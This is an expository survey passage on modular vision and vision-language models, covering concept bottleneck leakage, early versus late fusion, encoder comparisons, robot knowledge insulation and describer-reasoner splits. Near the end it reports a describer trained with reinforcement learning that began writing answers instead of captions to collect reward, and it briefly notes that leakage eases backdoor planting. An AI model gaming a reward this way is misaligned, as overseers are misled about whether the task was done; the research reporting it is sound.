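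The researchers had chosen the tree because they knew the task. When they let training choose between the layouts and gave the tree an initial probability of 10%, the networks mostly stayed with the chain and had error rates of 32% or 48% on the hardest version, depending on the type of module. With an initial probability of 90%, the error rate was below 0.5%. Letting the modules learn which word of the question to handle also failed on the hardest version, with an error rate of 27%, but this fell to 2.8% when each character had two partners in training. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) likewise found that useful layouts do not emerge automatically when a network learns layouts and modules together. To encourage structure, they had to make successive networks learn from one another's layouts. Separation therefore helps with new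 combinations when it matches the structure of the problem, but end-to-end training doesn't reliably find that structure.

### From rendered shapes to photographs

Yi's vision network produces its table before anyone asks a question, which works because a few properties are enough to answer any question built from CLEVR's templates. But nobody could list in advance everything a person might ask about a photograph of a street market.

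VisProg from the Allen Institute for AI and ViperGPT from Columbia University, which became well known in 2023, dropped the fixed table. In both, a large language model writes a short program for each question, and the program calls ready-made vision models. To check whether a picture contains more people than bicycles, the program can run an object detector twice and compare the counts. The language model needs only a few examples or a description of the available functions, so nobody has to train it on annotated programs.

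The programs are as readable as Yi's, but both systems include a function that sends a question to an ordinary end-to-end network and returns its answer without showing how the network reached it. A program can therefore look like a sensible sequence of steps even when most of the reasoning happens inside one opaque call.

Later models also use tools, but without the restriction. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, can crop, enlarge and rotate an image while it reasons, and then process the resulting image directly. The list of tool calls shows which part of the image the model examined, but the visual content of that part enters its reasoning as embeddings.

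### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models keep the fixed list but let neural networks do the work on both sides of it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for images. One part of the model, f, scores concepts such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and the other, g, predicts the label from those scores. Someone has to annotate the training images with both the concepts c and the label y. There are then three ways to train the model:

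- Independent training: f learns to predict the concepts from images, and g learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The parts meet for the first time when the model is in use.
- Sequential training: f learns first, and g then learns from f's scores, so g can adjust to f's habitual mistakes.
- Joint training: both parts learn together by minimising L(label) + λ × L(concepts), where L measures error and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero, this is plain end-to-end training.

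Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts from radiology. In the other, it identified 200 species in about 12,000 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The "standard" model in the table has no concepts:

| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds, backgrounds switched: wrong species |
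|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays, where a sequential model matched the standard one with only a quarter of the data. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The last column shows results from a test in which each species appeared against one type of background during training and a different type during testing. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to confuse it with any of them.

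A simple case shows when a bottleneck should help accuracy. Suppose the label depends linearly on k concepts, which depend linearly on d input numbers, and that σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the label and in the concepts. Excess error is the error above the lowest achievable level. Koh and colleagues show that with very large training sets,

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

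With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the bound is 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything about the input that matters to the label, which is seldom true in practice.

These models are attractive mainly because a person can correct them. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and let g recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten helped the independent model most, because its g had learned from true concepts. But correcting the concepts made a joint model with a very small λ slightly worse.

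The simulation makes the bird models look somewhat better than they are. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes, so each correction came from a description of the correct species rather than from someone looking at the photograph. They did limit the corrections to visible parts of the bird.

### What a score can carry besides its name

A correction can only make things worse if g was using the score for something other than the concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training X-ray models with a single concept. They compared these with a predictor that received the true value of the concept. The table gives the typical error for one of the ten concepts and for all of them together:

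| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Knowing the concept perfectly gives an error of 0.80, but the joint model's error was 0.44 with a single score that was supposed to represent the same concept. That is almost as low as its error with all ten concepts, so the score must have carried a great deal of other information about the grade. In the last column, the error with all ten true values is only 0.16, so most of the models' ordinary error comes from reading the X-ray rather than from reasoning with the concepts.

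This kind of leakage can occur, for example, in a set of 100 X-rays that all show a bone spur, half from patients with severe arthritis and half from patients with mild arthritis. The concept "bone spur" is true of every image, so it can't distinguish severe cases from mild ones. Suppose f scores the severe cases 0.99 and the mild ones 0.91. Both scores mean that a spur is present, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But g can still classify every image correctly by predicting "severe" whenever the score is above 0.95.

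*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ĉ give about the label y beyond what the true concepts c give:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Here that is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, everything there is to know about the label. If a doctor now confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, g predicts "severe" for every patient and is wrong half the time. She has entered a true statement and made the model useless.

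Joint training favors this code. With the usual concept loss, −ln(score), scoring every image 0.99 gives an average loss of 0.010, while the coded scores give 0.052. But the code also reduces the label loss from ln 2 = 0.693, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. It therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ × 0.042 is less than 0.693, where λ is the weight on the concept loss. This holds for any λ below about 16, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

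Training the parts one after the other does not necessarily prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score images of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all the fours and fives, so both concepts were false for every image. They then trained a second network to tell odd from even digits using those two scores. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles it more than a 0 does. The first network was never trained to tell odd from even digits, so concept scores can leak information about a label even when the network producing them isn't trained to predict it.

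Leakage is also hard to notice because the concepts and labels can both be correct. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious fix is to round the scores to yes or no before passing them to g. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on artificial data where the concepts carried no information about the label. In the X-ray example, rounding would remove the difference between 0.99 and 0.91.

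Researchers disagree about whether rounding concepts is enough to prevent leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues hold that a model with rounded concepts and independent training has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data. Both can be right, because whether rounded concepts leak depends on how g is trained. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and g can learn such a code if it trains on f's rounded outputs. It can't if it trains only on true concepts, though f's mistakes can still affect its answers.

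Other repairs worked less well. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra, unnamed score to hold whatever the named concepts missed, but the scores for the named concepts still carried information about each other. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't solve the problem either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

Recent work has concentrated on measuring leakage. Parisini and colleagues measure how much more information the scores carry about the label, and about each other, than the true concepts do. They report that these two measures are better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to corrections. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure that followed the expected trends on synthetic data, though its stability depended on the classifier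 used to estimate it.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

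Stopping leakage lowers a model's accuracy more when its list of concepts is less complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. In a test with only 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the independent model's.

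Earlier models of this kind often stopped responding to corrections because g did not have to use the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises wrong labels when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. The resulting model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted values for a given species were also in the independent model's top five. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starts, and 2.0 for a model trained without the extra term.

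This is good evidence that a leaky model can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that people can understand its decisions. The leaky model's accuracy was 25.7 points higher than the independent model's, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the independent model was wrong. Many of those answers probably depend on the 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain a leaky model's predictions, but points out that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a leak-free model's predictions either. He also regards worries about safety as legitimate and doesn't try to refute them. These include worries that models may rely on accidental patterns in the training data and that they may stop responding to corrections when conditions change.

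For a bird guide, the extra accuracy is probably worth having. Parisini and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode its prediction about spread in the score for grade. A doctor who checks the grade and approves the treatment can't see that the recommendation also depends on this prediction. If she corrects the grade, she may also erase the prediction. Parisini and colleagues also cite evidence that leakage makes it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker control the model's predictions.

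A readable interface therefore supports inspection only to the extent that little other information passes through or around it. Yi's table meets this condition because the code that answers the question receives only the table and the program. For a concept bottleneck, an auditor can estimate how much extra information gets through by retraining the second part on the true concept values and comparing its accuracy with the original's. If the retrained version does much worse, the original was using information that the concept names don't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest similarly comparing rounded and unrounded scores to find which concepts are missing from the list, so that experts can name and add them.

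## Vision encoders attached to language models, or one model trained on everything

People can check Yi's table of objects against the picture it describes, but they can't do the same with the few hundred embeddings that connect vision to language in a typical vision-language model. The engineers who build these models argue mostly about how to train them. In late fusion, they connect a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. In early fusion, they train one network on images and text from the start. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) says that most models use late fusion and that this makes efficient use of existing models. It also says that the two parts learned from different data and for different purposes, which may limit how closely they can work together.

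### One photograph, two routes

Suppose someone uploads a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a dog on a red sofa and asks what colour the sofa is. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector. To give the photograph a similar form, both designs cut it into 16 × 16 = 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide and 14 high. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

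In late fusion, three parts then work in sequence, as *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes:

1. The vision encoder processes all 256 patches together. In each layer, every patch's vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of red cloth can come to reflect that the cloth belongs to a sofa.
2. The connector converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for its own tokens.
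3. The language model receives the 256 converted vectors and the question, and produces the answer one token at a time.

Two early models made this design popular. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) froze both pretrained parts during training. It condensed each image into 64 vectors and added layers to the language model that took these vectors as input. LLaVA (2023) used a single matrix as its connector and put the image vectors directly into the sequence of text tokens. A matrix that converts vectors of 1,024 numbers from the encoder into vectors of 4,096 numbers for the language model has about four million weights, compared with seven billion in a small language model.

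Early fusion leaves out the vision encoder. A matrix turns the 588 numbers of each patch directly into a vector of the right length, and the network's shared layers do the rest of the processing. *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains that only errors on text tokens count in this kind of training. The network learns to process images because doing so helps it predict text.

Meta's Chameleon (2024), the best-known early example, converts images into discrete tokens instead. It represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as 1,024 codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192. Each code carries at most 13 bits, so the image shrinks from about 786 kilobytes to less than 2. The component that assigns the codes was trained beforehand, so even Chameleon has a separately trained perception stage.

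Recent models use nearly every combination. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer keeps its encoder frozen, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. It lists models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab as having no encoder. However, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested a separate vision encoder taken from the largest Gemma 4 model it examined, so the Gemma family seems to include both designs.

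Larger images take more computation in either design. At 448 × 448 pixels, the photograph becomes 1,024 tokens, and the network must compare 16 times as many pairs of image tokens. In late fusion, the connector can merge neighbouring vectors before they reach the language model.

The designs also share an unexpected form of encapsulation. In most current models, the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on what precedes it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the image vectors therefore contain nothing from the question, even deep inside the language model. The photograph gets the same vectors whether the user asks about the sofa or the dog. This encapsulation results from the order of the tokens and doesn't require a separate encoder.

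### 457 models at equal compute

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models, with 300 million to 4 billion parameters, to find out whether late fusion has an inherent advantage. They trained both early-fusion and late-fusion models from scratch, so the separate encoder in their late-fusion models was trained jointly with the rest of the model.

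They estimated the computing operations needed for training as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and added the encoder's share for late fusion. They then measured the loss L, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token in documents it has not seen. In both designs,

L ∝ C^(−0.049),

so ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better at small sizes, and the difference shrank as the models grew. For the same amount of computing, the best late-fusion models needed more parameters, while early-fusion models needed more training tokens. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about images, early fusion averaged 47.6% and late fusion 46.8%, a gap too small to settle anything by itself.

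Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from a pretrained language model. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed training, but it could need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. This is not surprising, because the pretrained model had already processed more than two trillion tokens of text.

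A mixture of experts brought a bigger improvement. In this design, some layers contain several smaller networks, and a learned router chooses which one processes each token. With eight experts, of which each token used one, early-fusion models reached a lower loss with the same compute at inference. The average score on image questions rose to 48.2%. Many experts handled mainly images or mainly text, but letting the router learn the assignments worked better than reserving experts for each in advance. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) suggests that experts help because vision needs much more training data than language, while language needs more parameters, and a mixture of experts can accommodate both.

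### What the encoder contributes

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) compared models without a visual encoder to models with SigLIP 2, a widely used pretrained encoder. The two did almost equally well on text, but the models without an encoder did worse on image tasks throughout the measured range. At the largest budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

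But the gap was narrowing. Chen and colleagues extend the curves and predict that the designs will perform equally well at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of their estimate for a recent flagship model. They expect this to happen first for scientific and technical problems, whose images are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams, and much later for captioning and reading text in images.

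In the models without an encoder, the loss on image tasks fell slowly and then dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues think the chain rule explains this. Only text tokens count towards the loss, so the network gets corrections for its image vectors only when text tokens use them. At first the image vectors are useless, so text tokens make little use of them and they improve slowly. In one layer of an eight-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 22% before the drop to 65% after it. A pretrained encoder avoids the slow phase because its vectors are useful from the start. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) cites a similar result for Tuna-2, whose version with an encoder learned faster at first but eventually fell behind the version without one.

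These comparisons change several things at once. Removing a pretrained encoder removes what it learned beforehand, the weights that only images use, and the stage that processes the image alone. Brown and colleagues varied these three separately. They trained every part themselves on the same data and counted the compute for all training stages, including any encoder pretraining.

| Design | Encoder pretrained separately | Weights only for images | Those weights come before image and text meet | Visual questions |
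|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | On par with an encoder trained from scratch |
| Encoder trained from scratch | No | Yes | Yes | Standard for comparison |
| Image-only parts inside the language model | No | Yes | No | Comparable |
| No encoder | No | No | No | Clearly worse |

Pretraining the encoder made little difference when it took up to about 15% of the budget, but at 60% the models got worse at both images and text. More pretraining made the encoder better at recognising objects but didn't help the whole model answer questions. Adding images only after the first quarter or more of the language model's training also lowered scores on visual questions, even though the total number of images was the same.

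Image-only weights, however, mattered a lot. The encoder had 400 million parameters, and adding the same number to the shared network instead left much of the gap, especially on charts and on reading text in images. But placing the image-only weights in the first layers of the language model worked about as well as putting them in an encoder. They therefore don't need to be trained separately, and the exact position of the boundary between them and the shared weights matters little.

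Brown and colleagues give two reasons why Shukor's study found no such advantage for the encoder. The study's encoder may have learned too slowly because of its learning rate setting. The study also averaged the loss over captions, mixed documents and plain text, which can hide a weakness that affects only images.

Brown and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Chen's forecast, because they used up to 2.9 × 10²² operations for training, well past the predicted crossover, and the models without an encoder were still behind. However, the studies trained their models differently. Brown and colleagues used up to 788 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for text models puts the most efficient ratio at about 20. Chen and colleagues found that training small models for longer than is efficient delays the crossover. Chen and colleagues also measured loss rather than correct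 answers. Even so, a forecast from smaller models is weaker evidence than a measurement at the size in question, so removing the encoder still appears to hurt performance on visual tasks.

One limit of Brown's study is that it used no ready-made encoders. In one case, its encoders learned from one or two billion captioned images, while SigLIP 2 learned from 40 billion samples. A company that can download such an encoder for free also has less reason to count its training cost.

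### Visual details that go unused

A language model may not use the information that a good vision encoder provides. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on tasks that require looking closely but no special knowledge. In one task, a dot marks a point in one photograph, and the model has to say which of four dots in a second photograph marks the corresponding point.

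They also solved the tasks with the vision encoder alone. For the matching task, they compared the encoder's vector for the marked patch with its vectors for the four candidates and chose the candidate whose vector was most similar. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. Training these models changed only the connector and left the encoder and the language model frozen, so the encoder's vectors were the same in both tests.

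| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

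On the first two tasks, the whole model did better without the photographs. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but it never produced the best whole model. Engineers who choose a perception module by testing it alone can therefore pick the wrong one.

Fu and colleagues ran several tests to find out where the information went:

- They repeated the direct comparison on the image vectors after the connector and in the layers of the language model. Accuracy held up, apart from drops in the final layer on some tasks. The information had survived the join.
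- They added up to ten learned vectors to the question and trained them on 1,000 examples, in case the model had trouble with the wording. Scores improved only slightly.
- They trained the encoder, the connector and the language model further, one at a time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most.
- They compared the answers with those for a blank image. The models favoured much the same options either way, which suggests that the language model's habits largely determined the answers.

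These results suggest that the problem is in the language model rather than the encoder or the connector. In terms of the data-processing inequality, z still contained the information, but g didn't use it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) even found that image vectors inside the language model were better for matching points than the vectors the model received. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from questions as simple as whether two circles overlap.

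The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole model, because a researcher who compares five vectors already knows what to compare and how, while the language model has to work this out from the question. Frozen parts might also work together unusually badly, but three widely used models whose encoders were trained further with the language model (Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL) showed the same kind of gap.

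Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often ordinary mistakes, such as calling a red traffic light green, have this cause. They trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect evidence of the right answer in the image vectors. For questions about colour, material and shape, the probe found such evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

A probe can be wrong too, so they calculated a lower bound by making the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. Let q be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and q₋ the share after blurring. If the probe reports nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does after blurring, then

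share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − q / q₋.

If the probe finds nothing in 15% of the errors, and in 60% after blurring, then at most 15 / 60, or a quarter, of the errors can be due to missing evidence. In at least three quarters, the model had evidence that it didn't use. The actual lower bounds on that share were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

A probe may still detect a pattern that the language model cannot use. Veikherman and colleagues therefore increased the model's attention to the relevant object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise improved accuracy in four model families, without training, by highlighting the regions that contained the evidence. Most of this work uses fairly small open models, because probing requires access to a model's internal vectors,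 so the size of the problem in the best commercial models is unknown.

### Why a simple connector can be enough

These failures seem to conflict with LLaVA's success. A matrix can rescale, rotate and mix the numbers in a vector, but it can't recognise anything. If a matrix is enough to connect two separately trained models, their vectors must already be organised in similar ways. Shukor and colleagues note that such models often need "surprisingly little adaptation" to work together. They cite, among others, Merullo and colleagues, who trained only a linear map between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model and obtained usable captions.

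The encoder's training probably explains part of this. CLIP, the encoder in many of these models, learned by matching images with their captions, so its vectors reflect what people mention when they describe a picture. People often mention a dog on a sofa, but they hardly ever describe which point on one dog's leg corresponds to which point on another's. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that CLIP gives the language model information about meaning in a form the model can use directly. They also investigated whether a strong language model can make up for weak visual features.

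*VLMs Need Words* (2026) supports this explanation. Models were much better at matching things that have names than things that don't, even though their internal vectors contained enough information to match both. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes removed much of the difference. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, so the language model can learn to use visual detail that has no name. A model whose connector is good enough for describing a photograph can therefore still be poor at comparing two photographs.

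Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. To say when the building in a photograph was finished, a model must first identify the building and then retrieve the date. If a text question names the building, the model only has to retrieve the date.

Early fusion might avoid such problems, but there is little evidence so far. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a surface from its texture. In four models, including Chameleon, the visual part contained the necessary information, and the problems began at the interface with language. Chameleon's image codes come from a separately trained part, so this result doesn't show what would happen in a model that processes image patches directly.

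### Blocking gradients in robot models

A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, often needs an additional part. Physical Intelligence builds such models from a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, and a smaller new network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal vectors into smooth motor commands. The expert lets the company's earlier model π0 update its commands 10 times per second, compared with about 1.3 times per second for a model that produces movements token by token.

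The expert starts with random weights, but end-to-end training uses its errors to update the backbone from the first step. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found evidence that this damages what the backbone already knows. When they told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of trash.

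Their solution, knowledge insulation, lets information flow from the backbone to the expert but blocks the corrections going back. The expert uses the backbone's vectors both in training and in operation, but the training procedure treats them as constants. If θ stands for the backbone's weights and L for the expert's error, the procedure sets

∂L/∂θ = 0.

The backbone still needs to learn about robots, so it is trained to predict the same movements as the expert, written as discrete tokens. It also continues to train on ordinary captions and questions about images. Once the robot is in use, only the expert produces the movements.

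Driess and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the block on gradients, the robot was worse at putting household items into a drawer in a room it had not seen in training, and had trouble following instructions. The version without the block did well at clearing a table when trained on data from one type of robot, but worse when trained on data from many. Freezing the backbone completely was worst, scoring 0%, because the backbone had never learned what robot control requires. Training on captions and image questions mattered most when the robot had to handle kinds of objects it had never encountered. With this data, the version without the block could also follow instructions well, so the two measures partly substitute for each other.

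π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the full method to reach a similar level at clearing a table. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the block alone, because π0 also lacked the discrete movements and the general image data. Driess and colleagues attribute much of the speed to training on discrete movements. This extra task increased the resources needed per training step by about 20%, but the method needed less overall because it learned faster.

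In the company's tests of its own method, the advantage varied. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the new model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On a simulated test of long tasks, the new model reached 85.8%, while a competing method reached 94.5%. The robots still ignored some instructions.

The ablation supports a partial form of separate training. The expert had to learn from the backbone without changing it, but the backbone also had to learn about movement. Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradients makes sense only if the backbone learns to predict actions in another way. This is compatible with Brown's finding that an encoder can learn from scratch together with a language model, because both parts began with random weights in that experiment and had no knowledge to lose.

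## Splitting a vision-language model into a describer and a reasoner

Engineers can split a vision-language model into two models that communicate in plain text. The describer looks at an image and writes down what it shows. The reasoner gets this description and the question, but not the image, and works out the answer. Any language model can take the text as input, so engineers can replace the reasoner without retraining the describer. Researchers can also read the description after a wrong answer to check whether it or the reasoning was at fault, whereas the parts of Physical Intelligence's robot models exchange vectors that people can't read.

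### Changing one part at a time

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used this design to compare vision-language models on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions cannot be answered without the image. It compared the models' perception by having each one describe the images and giving all the descriptions to the same reasoner, GPT-3.5. To find out whether weak reasoning was holding a model back, it kept that model's descriptions and changed the reasoner.

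A made-up example shows how this assigns blame. Two models describe the images for 100 questions, and a weak and a strong reasoner answer from the descriptions. The table gives the number of right answers:

| Describer | Weak reasoner | Strong reasoner | Describer answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Model B | 55 | 70 | 58 |

Model B gets 58 answers right by itself, but the strong reasoner gets 70 right from B's descriptions. Leaving lucky guesses aside, B wrote down enough information on at least 12 questions but still answered them wrong, so its reasoning was at fault. Model A gains almost nothing from the strong reasoner, which suggests that A's descriptions are the problem. For the 30 questions that the strong reasoner gets wrong with B's descriptions, either the descriptions or the strong reasoner may be at fault.

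The 30-point gap between the worst pair and the best is harder to divide between the describer and the reasoner. Replacing describer A with B adds 15 points, and then replacing the reasoner adds another 15. In the opposite order, the new reasoner adds 2 points and the new describer adds 28. The split depends on the order because a strong reasoner helps more when the description contains the necessary information.

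Real scores in *Prism* show the same pattern. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote the descriptions, replacing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger Llama 3 as the reasoner left the score at 38.5%. When GPT-4o wrote them, the same change raised the score from 54.7% to 59.3%.

GPT-4o, a strong model, scored almost as well when it wrote a description and then answered from that text alone (61%) as when it answered directly (61.6%). For this comparison, a random choice replaced any reply that matched none of the options. Most small models did better when GPT-3.5 reasoned for them, while some of the best large ones did worse.

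Qiao and colleagues concluded that a small model could be a good describer if a large one did the reasoning. They trained describers with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which scored 43.3% and 43.7% when paired with GPT-3.5. A model similar to the smaller describer but trained to answer questions itself scored 34.5%.

### What suffers when models shrink

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) found in *Downscaling Intelligence* that describing images depends more on the size of the language model than this suggests. They built vision-language models with the same vision encoder and four sizes of the same language model, from 8 billion down to 0.6 billion parameters. With the smallest language model, performance fell by 48% on locating things in an image and by 38% on one test of judging which images look alike. It fell only modestly on most tasks, including science questions, even though a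 vision-language model's knowledge comes from its language model.

They then used the method from *Prism* to shrink one part at a time. Shrinking the describer from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 7 points on MMStar. Shrinking the reasoner lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Even on questions designed to test logical reasoning, shrinking the describer reduced accuracy at least about as much as shrinking the reasoner.

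This fits the earlier evidence that language models often fail to use details their vision encoders supply. The language model has to find the relevant detail in the image vectors and put it into words. "Perception" in these studies therefore includes much of what the language model does, and the describer and reasoner do not correspond to the vision encoder and language model.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Qiao's describers had been trained on captions, and Endo and Yeung-Levy found that training on 950,000 captions made small describers much less of a handicap. But captions don't teach a model to pick out what a particular question requires, so Endo and Yeung-Levy trained describers to write down the details relevant to each question. With a reasoner that worked step by step, their system beat Qiao's on a wide range of tasks, using a describer about 12 times smaller and a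 reasoner 41 times smaller. Newer language models probably explain some of the improvement, since Qiao's reasoner dated from 2024.

### Rewarding the describer when the reasoner succeeds

A describer that learns from captions gets no feedback on whether its descriptions help anyone answer a question. End-to-end training would supply this feedback, but it can't send corrections backwards through words. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, use reinforcement learning instead:

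1. The describer receives an image and a question and writes four captions.
2. A text-only reasoner, which stays fixed during training, answers the question from each caption.
3. A caption earns a reward R of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes captions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the caption's advantage,

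A = (R − average R) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the four rewards. If one caption out of four leads to the right answer, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The successful caption gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards don't show which caption was better.

On seven tests of visual mathematics, science and logic, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.0% on its own. Having it describe the images for a newer reasoner, Qwen3-8B, raised the average to 47.5% without any training. Rewarding the describer for solving problems itself raised it to 50.5%, and rewarding its captions raised it to 53.2%. About half of the total gain therefore came from the better reasoner, which the split made easy to add, rather than from the split itself. Gou and colleagues chose which version of each trained model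 to report by its average on the same seven tests, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

The reasoner can be replaced after the describer is trained. Gou and colleagues trained the describer with one reasoner and then paired it with several others. The describer's advantage over one without caption training stayed the same or grew with stronger reasoners. The largest describer, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 52.8% alone and 58.0% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The three smaller describers each cost less than $300 to train.

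Training the describer with the strongest reasoner, Qwen3-8B, led to a lower average (51.3%) than training it with an older, weaker one (53.2%). Gou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B could often find the answer from a short caption, so the describer learned to leave details out.

The describer also increasingly wrote solutions instead of captions, which earned the reward whenever the solutions were right. This is a form of leakage, since text meant to describe the image contains the answer. Gou and colleagues reduced the reward for right answers that came without a real caption. After that, more than 95% of the texts contained a real caption until late in training.

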